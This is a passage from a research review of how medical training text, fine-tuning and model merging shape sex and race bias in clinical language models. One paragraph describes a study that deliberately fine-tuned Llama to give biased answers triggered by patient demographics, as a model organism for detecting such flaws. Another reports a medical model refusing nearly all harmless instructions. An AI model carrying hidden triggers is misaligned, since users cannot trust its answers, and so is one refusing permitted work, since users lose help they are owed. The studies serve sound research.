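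Chen and colleagues write that every kind of further training in the Llama 2 family reduced the preference for Black people in English, but in their figures chat training raised the number of diseases showing that preference from 70 to 86. They also suggest that the mix of pretraining text matters more than later training, so continued pretraining on medical text may not correct a model's associations between diseases and demographic groups. Meditron's small changes are consistent with this, but the probe is so sensitive to word preferences that it might miss real improvements.

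### When a model exaggerates its training text

In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama, an open imitation of the data used to train the first Llama, for words for gender and race within a 100-word window around mentions of 18 diseases. About 43 percent of disease mentions had a gender word nearby, but only 8 percent had a word for race. Of the racial mentions, 46 percent referred to Black people, who make up 12 percent of the US population, and 38 percent referred to White people.

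Chen and colleagues counted far more mentions of White people than of any other group. The two studies used different corpora and keyword lists, and both had trouble with words that are also colours. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "Black" mentions may not refer to race.

They also suggest that authors tend to treat White as the default and leave it unstated, which could greatly distort the counts. For example, if 70 of 100 patients with a disease are White and 30 are Black, and authors state the race of 10 percent of the White patients and 40 percent of the Black ones, the text identifies 7 patients as White and 12 as Black. A model that learned from these mentions would estimate that 63 percent of patients are Black, more than twice the true share, even though every report is accurate.

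Hansen and colleagues compared their counts with real patient numbers and with the patients GPT-4 invented in the earlier study by Zack and colleagues. Black patients were overrepresented in the text for every disease except hepatitis B. They were even more overrepresented among GPT-4's patients, particularly for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. For tuberculosis, Hispanic patients were underrepresented in the text but overrepresented among GPT-4's patients, so simple co-occurrence cannot explain GPT-4's result.

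The researchers suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of the text, or may connect a group to a disease through something else, such as poverty. A third possibility is that GPT-4 described the most typical patient each time. The comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, which may differ from RedPajama.

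### Sex and race in published case reports

Case reports almost always state the patient's sex, and they describe more men than women. Allotey, Allotey-Reidpath and Reidpath (2017), in *Gender bias in clinical case reports*, examined 2,742 reports in five leading medical journals, using the subject headings in the PubMed database. Only 40 reports had no heading for the patient's sex. Of the 2,582 reports about patients of a single sex, 54.8 percent were about men.

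Allotey and colleagues found that reports on men and women covered broadly similar conditions but differed in the details. "Infarction" appeared in the headings of 36 reports on men. It was not among the ten most common disease words for women, so it appeared in at most 21 reports on women, a ratio of at least 1.7 to 1. Ducel and colleagues found a ratio of eight to one in heart attack cases written by fine-tuned French models.

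*Sex and Gender Bias in Covid-19 Clinical Case Reports* (Salter-Volz, Oyasu and colleagues, 2021) found a wider gap in 494 reports from the first months of the pandemic. Of these, 45 percent described only male patients and 30 percent described only female patients. Among reports on kidney problems, 23 described only men and 2 described only women.

Some of this imbalance reflects real differences in disease, because men were more likely to need hospital care for Covid-19 and to suffer kidney injury from it. But the choice of patients also varied with the gender of the last (senior) author. Reports with a male last author described only men about 1.5 times as often as they described only women, compared with 1.1 times for reports with a female last author. A model trained on these reports would learn both the differences in disease and the authors' choices, with no way to tell them apart.

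In *The frequency of reporting race, ethnicity, and skin phototypes in dermatology*, Chung, Jablon and colleagues (2023) found that only 20.0 percent of 1,249 skin disease reports from 2021 and 2022 mentioned race or ethnicity. An earlier review of 186 reports had found that 40.8 percent did. The age of a corpus may therefore affect how many links between race and disease a model can learn from it.

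Of the 250 patients whose race Chung and colleagues could identify from the text, 53 percent were White and 15 percent were Black. The journal that supplied most of the reports tells authors to leave out race unless it is relevant. If authors follow that rule, mentions of race will come disproportionately from cases in which they think it matters. But the rule's effect is uncertain, because 78 percent of reports on hereditary diseases mentioned neither race nor skin type, even though some of these diseases are more common in particular groups.

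Case reports might also mislead a model because authors select unusual patients. A doctor has more reason to write up breast cancer in a man than in a woman, so training on such reports could weaken the model's accurate association of breast cancer with women. Seehusen, Gaurav and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploratory Study of Published Case Reports Using a Systematic Typology*, classified 673 reports from 12 journals by their main contribution. For 59.1 percent, it was to spread knowledge of something doctors had already described, and only 1.2 percent were published mainly because they were astonishing. Most case reports are therefore not medical firsts, but a known condition can still be rare, and the study did not measure how typical the patients were.

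### CLIMB's case-report hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues use co-occurrence to explain why Asclepius scored worse than Meditron on AssocMAD. They suggest that the case reports behind Asclepius, from the PMC-Patients collection, link diagnoses to patients' demographics more often than Meditron's research articles do. However, they did not count these links in either set of texts, and they leave the study of medical datasets to future work.

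The hypothesis would explain why Asclepius improved less than Meditron relative to Llama 2 Chat. It would not explain a rise in bias, because Asclepius scored lower than Llama 2 Chat.

Published research articles give the hypothesis mixed support. *Adherence to Updated Race and Ethnicity Reporting Guidance in Ophthalmology Journals* covers 525 articles from 2023 and 2024, of which 89.9 percent reported sex or gender and 54.3 percent reported race or ethnicity. In *Racial and Ethnic Reporting and Representation in US Alzheimer Clinical Trials*, about half of 71 published trials reported race. These articles reported race more than twice as often as the skin disease reports did. The fields and dates differ, but the figures do not suggest that case reports mention race more often.

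How an article mentions race may matter more than how often it does. A research article usually reports the make-up of its whole sample, so several groups appear alongside the same disease, whereas a case report links one group to one diagnosis. Among the ophthalmology articles that reported race or ethnicity, 75.8 percent did so in a table. Meditron's developers removed tables before training, so its training text may contain fewer racial labels than the original articles did.

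A more serious difficulty is that AssocMAD measures links to first names, but case reports omit patients' names to protect their privacy. A report about a Black woman with sarcoidosis could affect the probability of particular names only if the model had already learned to link those names with Black women. This is possible, but less direct than the hypothesis suggests. The PubMed databases that supplied Meditron's papers also contain case reports, so both sets of texts include them, in different proportions.

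Researchers could test the hypothesis by training copies of one model on each kind of text. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) takes a related approach, with models trained from scratch on medical or general text.

### Teaching cases and outdated formulas

Developers often use examination questions for supervised fine-tuning, and many of these questions describe short invented cases like the ones medical schools write for teaching. *Race, ethnicity, and gender representation in clinical case vignettes* compares 278 teaching cases from a medical school in North Carolina with 983 from one in Minnesota. Race was missing from 76.6 percent of the North Carolina cases and 96.7 percent of the Minnesota cases. Almost all the cases stated the patient's sex, and male patients slightly outnumbered female patients at both schools. If examination questions are similar, a model trained on them has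 many chances to link diseases to sex but few to link them to race.

Text can also state a racial rule outright. Until 2021, the standard American equations for kidney function multiplied the result by about 1.2 if the patient was Black, which could make kidney disease look milder than it was. Medical organisations have since dropped that adjustment, but papers containing it remain in the databases that developers use to build their corpora. Counting these papers would not show what a model learns from them, because articles that criticise the adjustment also have to describe it.

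Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, studied disputed medical claims in general rather than racial formulas in particular. They found that a "non-negligible portion" of the documents they examined supported such claims, and that models can repeat the claims.

Jia and colleagues also found that models handle clinical jargon better when it appears more often in the major pretraining corpora. Much of the jargon common in hospital notes is rare in those corpora, so the notes may have a large influence on a model when developers add them later, as in the worked example where nine-tenths of the text about a disease was medical.

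### Descriptions of patients in hospital notes

Hospital notes contain judgements about patients as well as diagnoses. In the notes Soetan examined, "refused" appeared 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens for Black patients and 7.75 times for White patients. The relative gap was larger for "refusing" (6.15 versus 1.69), while "cooperative" was less common for Black patients (3.08 versus 4.61). A model trained on such notes could learn to associate Black patients with resistance to care, although the word counts alone don't show whether staff described similar behaviour differently.

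The rates appear to come from a small sample. Every rate for Black patients is a multiple of 0.769, the rate that one occurrence in 13,000 tokens would give. By the same reasoning, the sample for White patients had about 89,000 tokens and the one for Asian patients only 2,100. "Refused" would then have appeared 20 times for Black patients and 69 times for White patients. If each occurrence is independent, the true ratio of the Black rate to the White rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 3.3. The range is probably wider, because one patient's notes may use the word several times.

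Small samples also weaken Soetan's argument that ClinicalBERT's bias did not come from its training notes. Soetan counts a contradiction whenever the notes differ in the opposite direction from the model's predictions, even if the difference is tiny. For example, ClinicalBERT was less likely to predict "agitated" for Black men and Black women than for White men, but the word was slightly more common in Black patients' notes, at 4.62 compared with 4.38. The rate of 4.62 is based on six occurrences in the sample. With five, it would have been 3.85, and the results for both Black men and Black women would have counted as agreements.

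The figures for "compliance" are also inconsistent. Soetan's main table gives a higher rate for Black patients (7.69 vs. 5.17), but the appendix gives a higher rate for White patients (8.21 vs. 6.43). The counts are reasonable evidence that the notes use "refused" more often for Black patients, but they are too few and too inconsistent to show that ClinicalBERT's associations arose independently of its training text.

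## Experiments that change only the training text

Released medical models differ in their chat training, the prompts that suit them and the amount of medical text they were trained on, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the text. Even models with the same name can behave very differently. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), the smallest of three MedGemma models kept 90 percent of its answers when the patient's demographics changed, while two larger versions of equal size kept 71 and 25 percent.

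A matched comparison removes some of these differences, but it cannot show that the medical content of the text caused a change, because further training on legal contracts might have changed the same score. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers need to train copies of one model on different corpora and keep everything else the same.

### Nine small models and three corpora

Researchers at M42, the Abu Dhabi health company behind Med42, came closest to changing only the training text in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*. They assembled HC4, a corpus of 89 billion tokens that consists almost entirely of research papers and abstracts. Clinical guidelines make up about 0.03 percent, and there are no hospital notes. About 9 percent comes from papers outside the PubMed databases, and the filter for those papers also admitted fields such as physics and engineering. For comparison, the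 researchers cut two general corpora to the same size: SlimPajama, a cleaned version of RedPajama, and FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages.

They then trained three architectures (GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral) from scratch on each corpus. The nine resulting models have between 124 and 179 million weights. These models have the same designs as the well-known models they are named after but share none of their training.

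The first test was non-medical. The researchers gave each model the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about real people, such as American actors and actresses, to complete. A program classified the completions as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers compared the share of each with its share in the original sentences. Completions from the HC4 models showed no significant shift for either gender, but on ethnicity they shifted towards neutral, most clearly for European Americans. Completions from models trained on web text more often shifted towards positive.

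The M42 researchers suggest that HC4 may portray groups in a more balanced way. A simpler explanation is that scientists write in a neutral tone, and a model trained on their papers writes that way about everyone. The test also measures how far a model's output departs from Wikipedia's text, not the gap between groups. In Wikipedia's sentences, 4.4 percent of those about men and 2.9 percent of those about women were negative, and a model that reproduced this gap exactly would show no shift.

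### Prescriptions for patients in pain

The second test used medical examination questions that mention pain. The researchers cut each case off after the sentence containing the word "pain" and added "He was prescribed" or "She was prescribed". GPT-4o then produced versions with different ethnic labels and a control version with none. The researchers made similar sets for age and gender, with 64 to 72 cases in each. For every version, they measured the probability that the next words would be the name of one of nine opioids or one of ten names for other painkillers.

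For each drug and group, they calculated

R = median over all cases of [P(drug, group stated) / P(drug, control)]

A drug counts as overprescribed if R is above 1 and as underprescribed if R is below 1, provided that the difference is statistically significant after a correction for the number of drugs and groups. The Net Bias Prescription Score is then

score = number of overprescribed drugs − number of underprescribed drugs

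so for opioids it runs from −9 to 9. The table shows the opioid scores for three of the seven ethnic groups.

| Training text | Architecture | White | American Indian or Alaska Native | Middle Eastern or North African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC4 | GPT-2 | +4 | −3 | 0 |
| HC4 | Llama 3 | +3 | +9 | +9 |
| HC4 | Mistral | +1 | +6 | +5 |
| SlimPajama | GPT-2 | −7 | −1 | −1 |
| SlimPajama | Llama 3 | −3 | +6 | +2 |
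| SlimPajama | Mistral | −1 | −5 | −2 |
| FineWeb | GPT-2 | −7 | −9 | −9 |
| FineWeb | Llama 3 | +6 | +8 | +3 |
| FineWeb | Mistral | −1 | −3 | −4 |

Across all seven groups, the models trained on HC4 had the strongest overprescription by ethnicity and less underprescription than the web-trained models. But architecture seems to matter about as much as the training text. When trained on FineWeb, the GPT-2 model lowered the probability of all nine opioids for American Indian patients, while the Llama model raised it for eight of the nine.

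The results for older patients are more consistent. When the case described the patient as elderly, the three HC4 models scored −2, −4 and −2 for opioids, while none of the six web-trained models scored below zero. Because all three architectures moved the same way, this is the study's best evidence that the training text made a difference. The models may have learned reasonable caution, since older people are more sensitive to opioids and doctors prescribe them carefully. But doctors are also careful about giving opioids to children, and the same three models scored +5, +5 and +3 for them, so learned caution cannot explain the whole pattern.

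### What the score misses

The Net Bias Prescription Score does not measure the size of a difference. A drug adds one point whether it becomes 1 percent more likely or ten times as likely in nearly every case. A drug that becomes twice as likely in 30 of 72 cases and stays the same in the rest adds nothing, because its median ratio is 1.

Opposite changes also cancel out in the score. For Middle Eastern patients, the GPT-2 model trained on HC4 raised the probability of four non-opioid names and lowered it for four others, so its score is 0, the same as for a model unaffected by ethnicity.

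A more serious problem is that the score compares each group with an unlabelled patient, not with other groups. The GPT-2 model trained on SlimPajama scored +9 on opioids for both women and men, although it cannot favour each sex over the other. The control prompts ended in "They were prescribed", so both scores probably reflect the model's response to that less common wording. Women's probabilities could also have risen twice as much as men's without changing either score.

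This affects the main finding about HC4. The Llama model trained on it scored above zero for all seven groups, including White patients, so stating any ethnicity made drug names more likely. Scores for Black and White patients did not differ consistently across models. They were +2 and +4 with GPT-2, +7 and +3 with Llama, and +1 and +1 with Mistral.

The Llama model also raised the probability of nine of the ten non-opioid painkillers for American Indian patients, along with all nine opioids. It became more likely to name painkillers in general, so the score doesn't show whether it favoured opioids over milder drugs. Dividing each opioid's probability by the total for all painkillers would show this.

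The word "prescription" describes these models' output only loosely. In one sample, about a man whose chest pain began at a bar, the Llama model trained on HC4 continued with an antibiotic, and the version trained on SlimPajama continued with a prescription for a heart-lung transplant.

### Differences that arise by chance

The M42 study gives one set of bias results for each combination of architecture and corpus, so it cannot show how much those results would change if training were repeated. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured this variation for general models. They tested ten copies of a 410-million-weight model that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets a model's initial weights and the order of its training data. Their score was the share of sentence pairs in which the model preferred a stereotype to its opposite, so 50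 percent is neutral. On one benchmark, the overall score varied by 3.9 percentage points between seeds, but the score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19.4.

Some of the differences between architectures in the M42 study could therefore be due to chance variation in training. Patterns that appear in all three architectures, like the one for elderly patients, are more trustworthy.

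Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models of one billion weights that differed only in their training data. The scores changed with the data, but rarely in a simple way. Removing Reddit text brought the gender scores closer to neutral on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. A model trained on a mixture of two corpora scored 63.5 percent, higher than the models trained on either corpus alone (61.0 and 61.9 percent). None of the 25 training sets was medical, but the results suggest that doubling the amount of medical text may not double its effect on bias.

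### From training to adaptation

The M42 models are roughly fifty times smaller than a typical seven-billion-weight medical model. The M42 researchers expect that some of the sensitivity to demographics might fade in larger models. Tests of current general models are consistent with this, since Young and Matthews found no reliable differences between groups on their pain cases. But those models also had chat training, so the results do not show whether size or chat training matters. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) supports using small models that take little compute to train for research on bias, but it compares them with BERT, which is about as small as M42's models.

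M42 also trained a separate tokenizer on each corpus, so a drug's name may be a single token in one model and several in another. Comparing each model with its own control prompts should remove much of the effect of this difference. Developers who adapt an existing model usually keep its tokenizer, so the difference would not arise.

The experiment differs most from ordinary medical fine-tuning in its starting point. A model trained only on HC4 learns its first associations from research papers, whereas fine-tuning has to shift associations that the model already learned from an enormous amount of general text.

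A comparison of two older models suggests that pretraining affects bias after medical fine-tuning. BioBERT is BERT with further training on PubMed articles, whereas PubMedBERT has the same architecture but was trained from scratch on similar text. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) compared versions of both after the same fine-tuning on hospital admission notes. Changing the stated gender in 9,829 test notes shifted PubMedBERT's predicted diagnoses more than BioBERT's, especially for transgender patients, of whom the training notes mentioned only seven. But for both models, the predicted risk of death differed by only 0.2 percentage points between women and men.

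M42's experiment is therefore good evidence that training on medical text and training on web text can produce different responses to the same demographic label. Its scores for particular groups are a poor guide to how an adapted model would behave. Experiments that continued training an existing model are better evidence of that, although the models they used are old and small.

### *Hurtful Words* and training on hospital notes

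In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020; not the CLIMB team) started with SciBERT, a BERT model trained on scientific papers. They trained it further on about two million notes from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. They ran their fill-in-the-blank test on both models, which makes it a matched comparison.

They took phrases from real notes, such as "this is a 45 yo [blank] with a pmh of diabetes" ("pmh" is past medical history), and measured the probability of male and female words in the blank. They used the baseline method of Kurita and colleagues to correct for the model's general tendency to favor male or female words. The next table gives their average scores as ratios. A figure of 2 means the topic doubles the probability of male words relative to female words, compared with the baseline. The last column is the plain ratio of men to women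 among patients with a record of that topic.

| Topic | Before notes | After notes | Men per woman among patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.8 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Diabetes | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Hypertension | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Addiction | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Mental illness | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Painkillers | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

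The difference between male and female words was significant for two of the eight topics before training and for seven afterwards. Zhang, Lu and colleagues conclude that the model absorbed the male majority in the notes. They cite hypertension, which is about equally common in men and women in the general population but appears more often in the notes of male patients.

The model seems to have learned more than facts about each disease. About 56 percent of the patients were men, or 1.3 men per woman, and the ratio was the same among diabetes patients. A well-calibrated model should therefore score about 1.0 for diabetes after the baseline correction, but this one scored 2.9. The scores for all eight topics moved towards men, even for mental illness, where most of the patients were women. Training may have exaggerated the male majority, or the correction may have failed to remove a general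 shift towards male words.

The researchers also used the trained model for 57 prediction tasks, such as whether a patient would die in hospital or had pneumonia. They froze its weights and trained a small classifier on its internal representations. Recall differed significantly between men and women on 13 tasks and was higher for men on eight of them. It differed significantly for Hispanic patients on seven tasks and was lower for them on all seven. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 57 tests, so most of these gaps are probably real. But the researchers did not run these tasks on SciBERT, so the gaps may have existed before the model was trained on any hospital notes.

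They then tried to remove the bias during training by penalising the model whenever a second network correctly predicted the patient's gender from its representations. The number of tasks with a significant gender gap in recall fell from 13 to 9, but the number with a significant gap on two other fairness measures stayed at 25 and 20. A new classifier could still recover the patient's gender from the representations after this training. The researchers doubt that removing gender is the right aim in medicine, where it is often relevant to the diagnosis.

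### Research papers compared with hospital notes

Later work indicates that the kind of medical text matters. Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, compared BERT with BioBERT, which is BERT trained further on PubMed text only. Their test uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. They pool words for different groups, draw four at random, and split them into two pairs. They then measure how much closer one set of diseases lies to the first pair than another set does. The score is the standard deviation of this measurement over 100 draws, so it is high when the choice of group words makes a large difference.

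| Link tested | BERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and diseases almost exclusive to one sex | 0.54 | 0.73* |
| Sex and diseases about equally common in both | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Race and diseases whose rates differ by race | 0.64 | 0.87* |
| Race and diseases almost exclusive to one sex | 0.70* | 0.65 |

Training on PubMed text raises the scores in the first and third rows, where a real difference exists, and lowers them in the other two, where none does. This is consistent with research papers replacing loose associations with knowledge. In *Hurtful Words*, by contrast, training on hospital notes made the model associate even hypertension more strongly with men.

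The evidence is still thin. The second row is based on ten diseases, and BERT's high score there was not significant. Gray and Wu tested each model's score separately, not the change between the two. Like AssocMAD, their score doesn't show the direction of a bias, although a further check on BioBERT found that "woman", "she" and "her" lay closest to the female diseases. LegalBERT, a BERT model in the same study trained on laws and court cases, also had a significant score for race and disease, so a model can evidently get a significant score on that test without medical training.

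In another study of small models, *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2022) found gender associations in ClinicalBERT that conflict with the medical literature. They found stronger bias in BioWordVec, an older kind of model that gives each word one fixed representation. The two models differ in architecture as well as training text, so the difference in bias can't be attributed to the text alone.

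Agmon, Singer and Radinsky (2024), in *Leveraging Temporal Trends for Training Contextual Word Embeddings to Address Bias*, kept the model and the text the same and changed how the model learned. They trained a very small BERT on abstracts of clinical trials, which have included more women in recent years. An extra training goal made the model's representations of abstracts from 2010–2013 hard to tell apart from those of 2016–2018. They then used the model to predict which patients would return to intensive care, and measured how well it ranked them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.64 for women and from 0.64 to 0.66 for men, so the gap between them stayed the same.

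### The missing experiment on larger models

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment on a large modern model, which would train copies of one base model on different medical corpora and compare their demographic bias. Researchers have used this design to measure accuracy. *Benchmarking for biomedical natural language processing tasks with a domain specific ALBERT* compares versions of one small model and reports that adding intensive-care notes to PubMed text lowered performance on several tasks. It names bias in the notes as a possible cause but does not measure that bias.

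Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning text can give a larger model a demographic bias. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes doing this deliberately to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to study how such flaws can be detected. For each bias, GPT-5.2 wrote about 2,000 exam-style medical questions. Llama was trained to give a biased answer, triggered by the patient's demographics, to 1,500 of them and the original answer to the other 500. Biased examples are far less concentrated in real medical corpora, so the experiment shows that fine-tuning can introduce a bias, but not that ordinary medical text would.

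A direct test would be to train separate copies of one base model, one each on case reports, research papers and hospital notes, with equal amounts of text and several random seeds for each. The test would also need a copy trained on non-medical text. If that copy's bias changed as much as the others', the cause would be further training itself, not the medical text. With low-rank adapters, a university laboratory could afford to run this test on a model with seven or eight billion weights.

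## What further training does to the base model's existing behaviour

Further training can change how a model answers questions about patients even if the new text contains nothing about sex or race. It can weaken the caution that the base model learned in chat training, or damage its ability to follow instructions. The base model's existing bias can also survive the training, and merging the model with another one afterwards can bring back behaviour that the training had changed. Any of these could explain bias in a medical model, as an alternative to the idea that the model learns bias from how often medical text mentions demographic groups near diagnoses.

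### Weakened chat training

Chat training usually teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and to avoid guessing without evidence. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) measures bias in fine-tuned models with BBQ-Lite, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. In one question, a boy and a girl stay after a maths lesson to talk to the teacher, and the model must say who is bad at maths. The right answer is that there is no way to know from the text.

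If developers train a chat model further on medical papers, the loss depends only on how well the model predicts those papers. This training doesn't reward neutral answers, so the weights that produce them may change, and the model may revert to a stereotype it learned in pretraining. Its bias score would then rise even though its associations between groups and traits are no stronger than before.

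Chat training changes little inside a model, so another small change might undo any neutrality it produces. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) compares raw models with their chat versions on questions about gender, religion, nationality and race. It uses centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models represent the same inputs. Corresponding layers scored at least 0.97 in the Llama and Gemma 3 models, even though chat training sometimes greatly changed how often a model declined to choose.

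*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that fine-tuning on even harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's safety training, though less than malicious data does. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* (2024) applies this point to medicine and adds that some medical models never had the safety training that general models receive. But both papers are about safety in general, and a model can refuse fewer harmful requests without becoming more biased.

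Medical models aren't consistently less safe than their general counterparts. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave 270 harmful instructions to models controlling a simulated hospital robot, and compared 14 medical models with their general counterparts. The medical models violated medical ethics 3.4 percentage points less often on average, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.451), and seven of the 14 were safer. The UltraMedical models were safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. MedGemma was less safe with 4 billion weights but safer with 27 billion.

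One of the nine categories of instruction covers discrimination, such as refusing water to a patient who speaks a foreign language. But the comparison of medical and general models combines all nine categories, and obeying a discriminatory order is different from making a biased diagnosis. Models in the Llama family also violated medical ethics in 80.7 percent of cases on average, so many of them had little room to become less cautious.

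*Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) measures gender bias after ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the model's own reasoning, one on clean inputs and the other on inputs with language errors. On BBQ, the larger set from which BBQ-Lite is drawn, the copy trained on errors was significantly more biased than the other, even when the test prompts contained no errors. The copy is unlikely to have learned new stereotypes from the model's own reasoning, so this is good evidence that training can change bias without teaching new stereotypes. Hospital notes also contain many errors and abbreviations, but the study did not test medical text.

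The Cross-Care figures for BioMistral give mixed support to the explanation that medical training partly undoes chat training. Chat training increased by 47 the number of diseases for which Mistral ranked women first, and medical training then reduced it by 20, which fits this explanation. But both kinds of training increased the number of diseases for which the model ranked Black people first, so medical training moved that number further from the base model's.

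Weakened chat training also can't explain changes in medical models that started from raw models, which had no chat training to lose. Medical training made one such model, Meditron 70B, rank women first for more diseases. For a medical model that started from a chat model, the explanation would be wrong if the model's bias rose while it still gave neutral answers as often as before.

### Lost instruction following

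A model that has partly lost the ability to follow instructions may assign similar probabilities to different answers, so almost any edit to the prompt, including a change to the patient's sex, can change its answer. OpenBioLLM-8B's sharp drop in recall on CLIMB is consistent with this explanation.

*Open (Clinical) LLMs are Sensitive to Instruction Phrasings* (Ceballos Arroyo, Munnangi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the wording of an instruction affects a model's performance. Twelve medical professionals each wrote instructions for 16 tasks, such as predicting deaths or finding drug names in hospital notes. The researchers tested these on three clinical models (Asclepius, Clinical Camel and MedAlpaca) and four general ones. On the yes-or-no tasks, they scored how well a model ranked patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores for the best and worst wordings of an instruction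 differed by as much as 0.6. The researchers read these answers from the model's probabilities, so unreadable output cannot explain the variation.

They conclude that the clinical models were especially sensitive to wording, but this was not true of all three. Clinical Camel's performance varied the most in finding drug names, while Asclepius's seemed to vary the least across the information extraction tasks.

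Wording also affected differences between groups of patients. When predicting deaths among 160 patients, Asclepius scored up to 0.35 lower for non-White patients than for White patients, depending on the wording. The largest gap for Llama 2 Chat 7B was 0.21. Between men and women, the largest gap was 0.19 for Asclepius and 0.16 for Llama 2 Chat 7B.

These figures are weak evidence that medical training widened the gaps. Only 49 of the patients were non-White. If one in eight of them died, their score would depend on about six deaths, and the racial gap would have a standard error of roughly 0.15. Choosing the largest gap from 12 wordings tends to pick out gaps that are large by chance. Llama 2 Chat is also the wrong baseline for Asclepius.

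It is also unclear whether losing instruction training makes a model more sensitive to wording. *POSIX* (2024) compares base models with their chat versions. The chat versions were mostly less sensitive to changes in the template of a multiple-choice question, but they tended to be more sensitive to other changes, especially in open-ended tasks. Undoing chat training could therefore make a model less sensitive to some changes in wording.

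A medical model can also follow an instruction too strictly. When Nakao and Takemoto added two reminders to be responsible, the share of harmless instructions that MedGemma 4B refused rose from 7.0 to 96.3 percent. They did not run the same test on its base model, so it is unclear whether medical training caused this.

Gourabathina and colleagues ask whether demographic differences in models' answers reflect brittle reasoning that any change to the text could expose. If the differences arise because an adapted model has become worse at following instructions, irrelevant edits such as extra spaces should change its answers about as often as demographic edits do. This explanation would be wrong for a model that handled irrelevant edits as well as its base model but responded more strongly than the base model to race, consistently in one direction.

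OpenBioLLM 70B is close to such a case. In Testoni and Calixto's test, its accuracy fell more when the added sentence described the patient as "homosexual" than when it used "heterosexual". General sensitivity to an extra sentence does not explain that difference, but the model's response to a particular word might.

### Bias that survives fine-tuning

The bias transfer hypothesis holds that social biases from pretraining persist after fine-tuning and affect the model's later work. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested this hypothesis on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. In one task, the model had to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. Before fine-tuning, the researchers tried adding noise to the model's word representations, removing gender information from them, or skipping pretraining.

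Bias after fine-tuning hardly changed, however much gender information the researchers removed. The model still recognised surgeons about 1.3 times as often if their biographies had originally used "he" rather than "she". The fine-tuning data mattered much more than the pretrained model's bias. A 10 percent increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 percent rise in the model's success rate for women relative to men, while a large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 percent.

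Pretraining mattered more in a second task, detecting toxic comments. The fine-tuned model classified the word "gay" on its own as toxic. Removing comments that mentioned particular groups from the fine-tuning data seemed to reduce bias only if the researchers had also skipped pretraining. Jin and Barbieri (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, also found that reducing a model's bias before fine-tuning can make it less biased on later tasks.

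*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) studied models that continue text, as most current medical models do. It gave them 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, it measured how much more often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male than when the pronoun was female. The table shows the average size of this difference, in percentage points, before and after chat training.

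| Model | Raw version | Chat version | Correlation across occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40.9 | 34.1 | 0.99 |
| Falcon 40B | 30.9 | 29.5 | 0.98 |

Chat training reduced the bias somewhat but left its pattern almost unchanged. The differences before and after training can be highly correlated even if the amount of bias changes. If every difference doubled, for example, the correlation would still be 1.

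The results for RoBERTa and for these newer models are compatible. RoBERTa learned a new task from labelled examples, so the labels strongly influenced its answers. Mistral and Falcon answered the same questions before and after training. Continued pretraining on medical papers is more like the Mistral and Falcon comparison, because it does not teach the model new labels. Meditron 70B's racial rankings fit this view, as medical training left most of them unchanged.

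Bias inherited from the base model can explain why a medical model is biased, but not why it is more biased than its base model. If the bias is inherited, its pattern across diagnoses should resemble the base model's, so a low correlation between the two would be evidence against inheritance. CLIMB's results show that inheritance is not the full explanation, because Asclepius and Meditron both inherited the biases of raw Llama-2-7B but have very different AssocMAD scores.

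### Merging with the base model

Merging a medical model with its base model restores some of the base model's weights, so it could bring back the base model's biases even if medical training had changed them. On CLIMB, the merged model BioMistral DARE and its base model, Mistral, both score 0.13 for female-only diagnoses and 0.81 for male-only ones.

The merge kept about half of the weight changes from medical training, but not necessarily half of the change in behaviour. On PubMedQA, it recovered 94 percent of the accuracy that BioMistral had lost through medical training. If bias responds in the same way, a merged model would show almost none of the change in bias caused by its medical training.

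Cross-Care tested BioMistral without the merge and found that medical training did shift the gender rankings. The merge may have kept CLIMB from detecting a similar shift, but the two benchmarks use different probes, so this is only suggestive. Running CLIMB on the unmerged BioMistral would test this. If it also scores 0.13 and 0.81, medical training never changed those scores and the merge did not restore them. Researchers could also vary the share of weight changes they keep and see how quickly the scores return to Mistral's.

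### Locating sex and race inside a model

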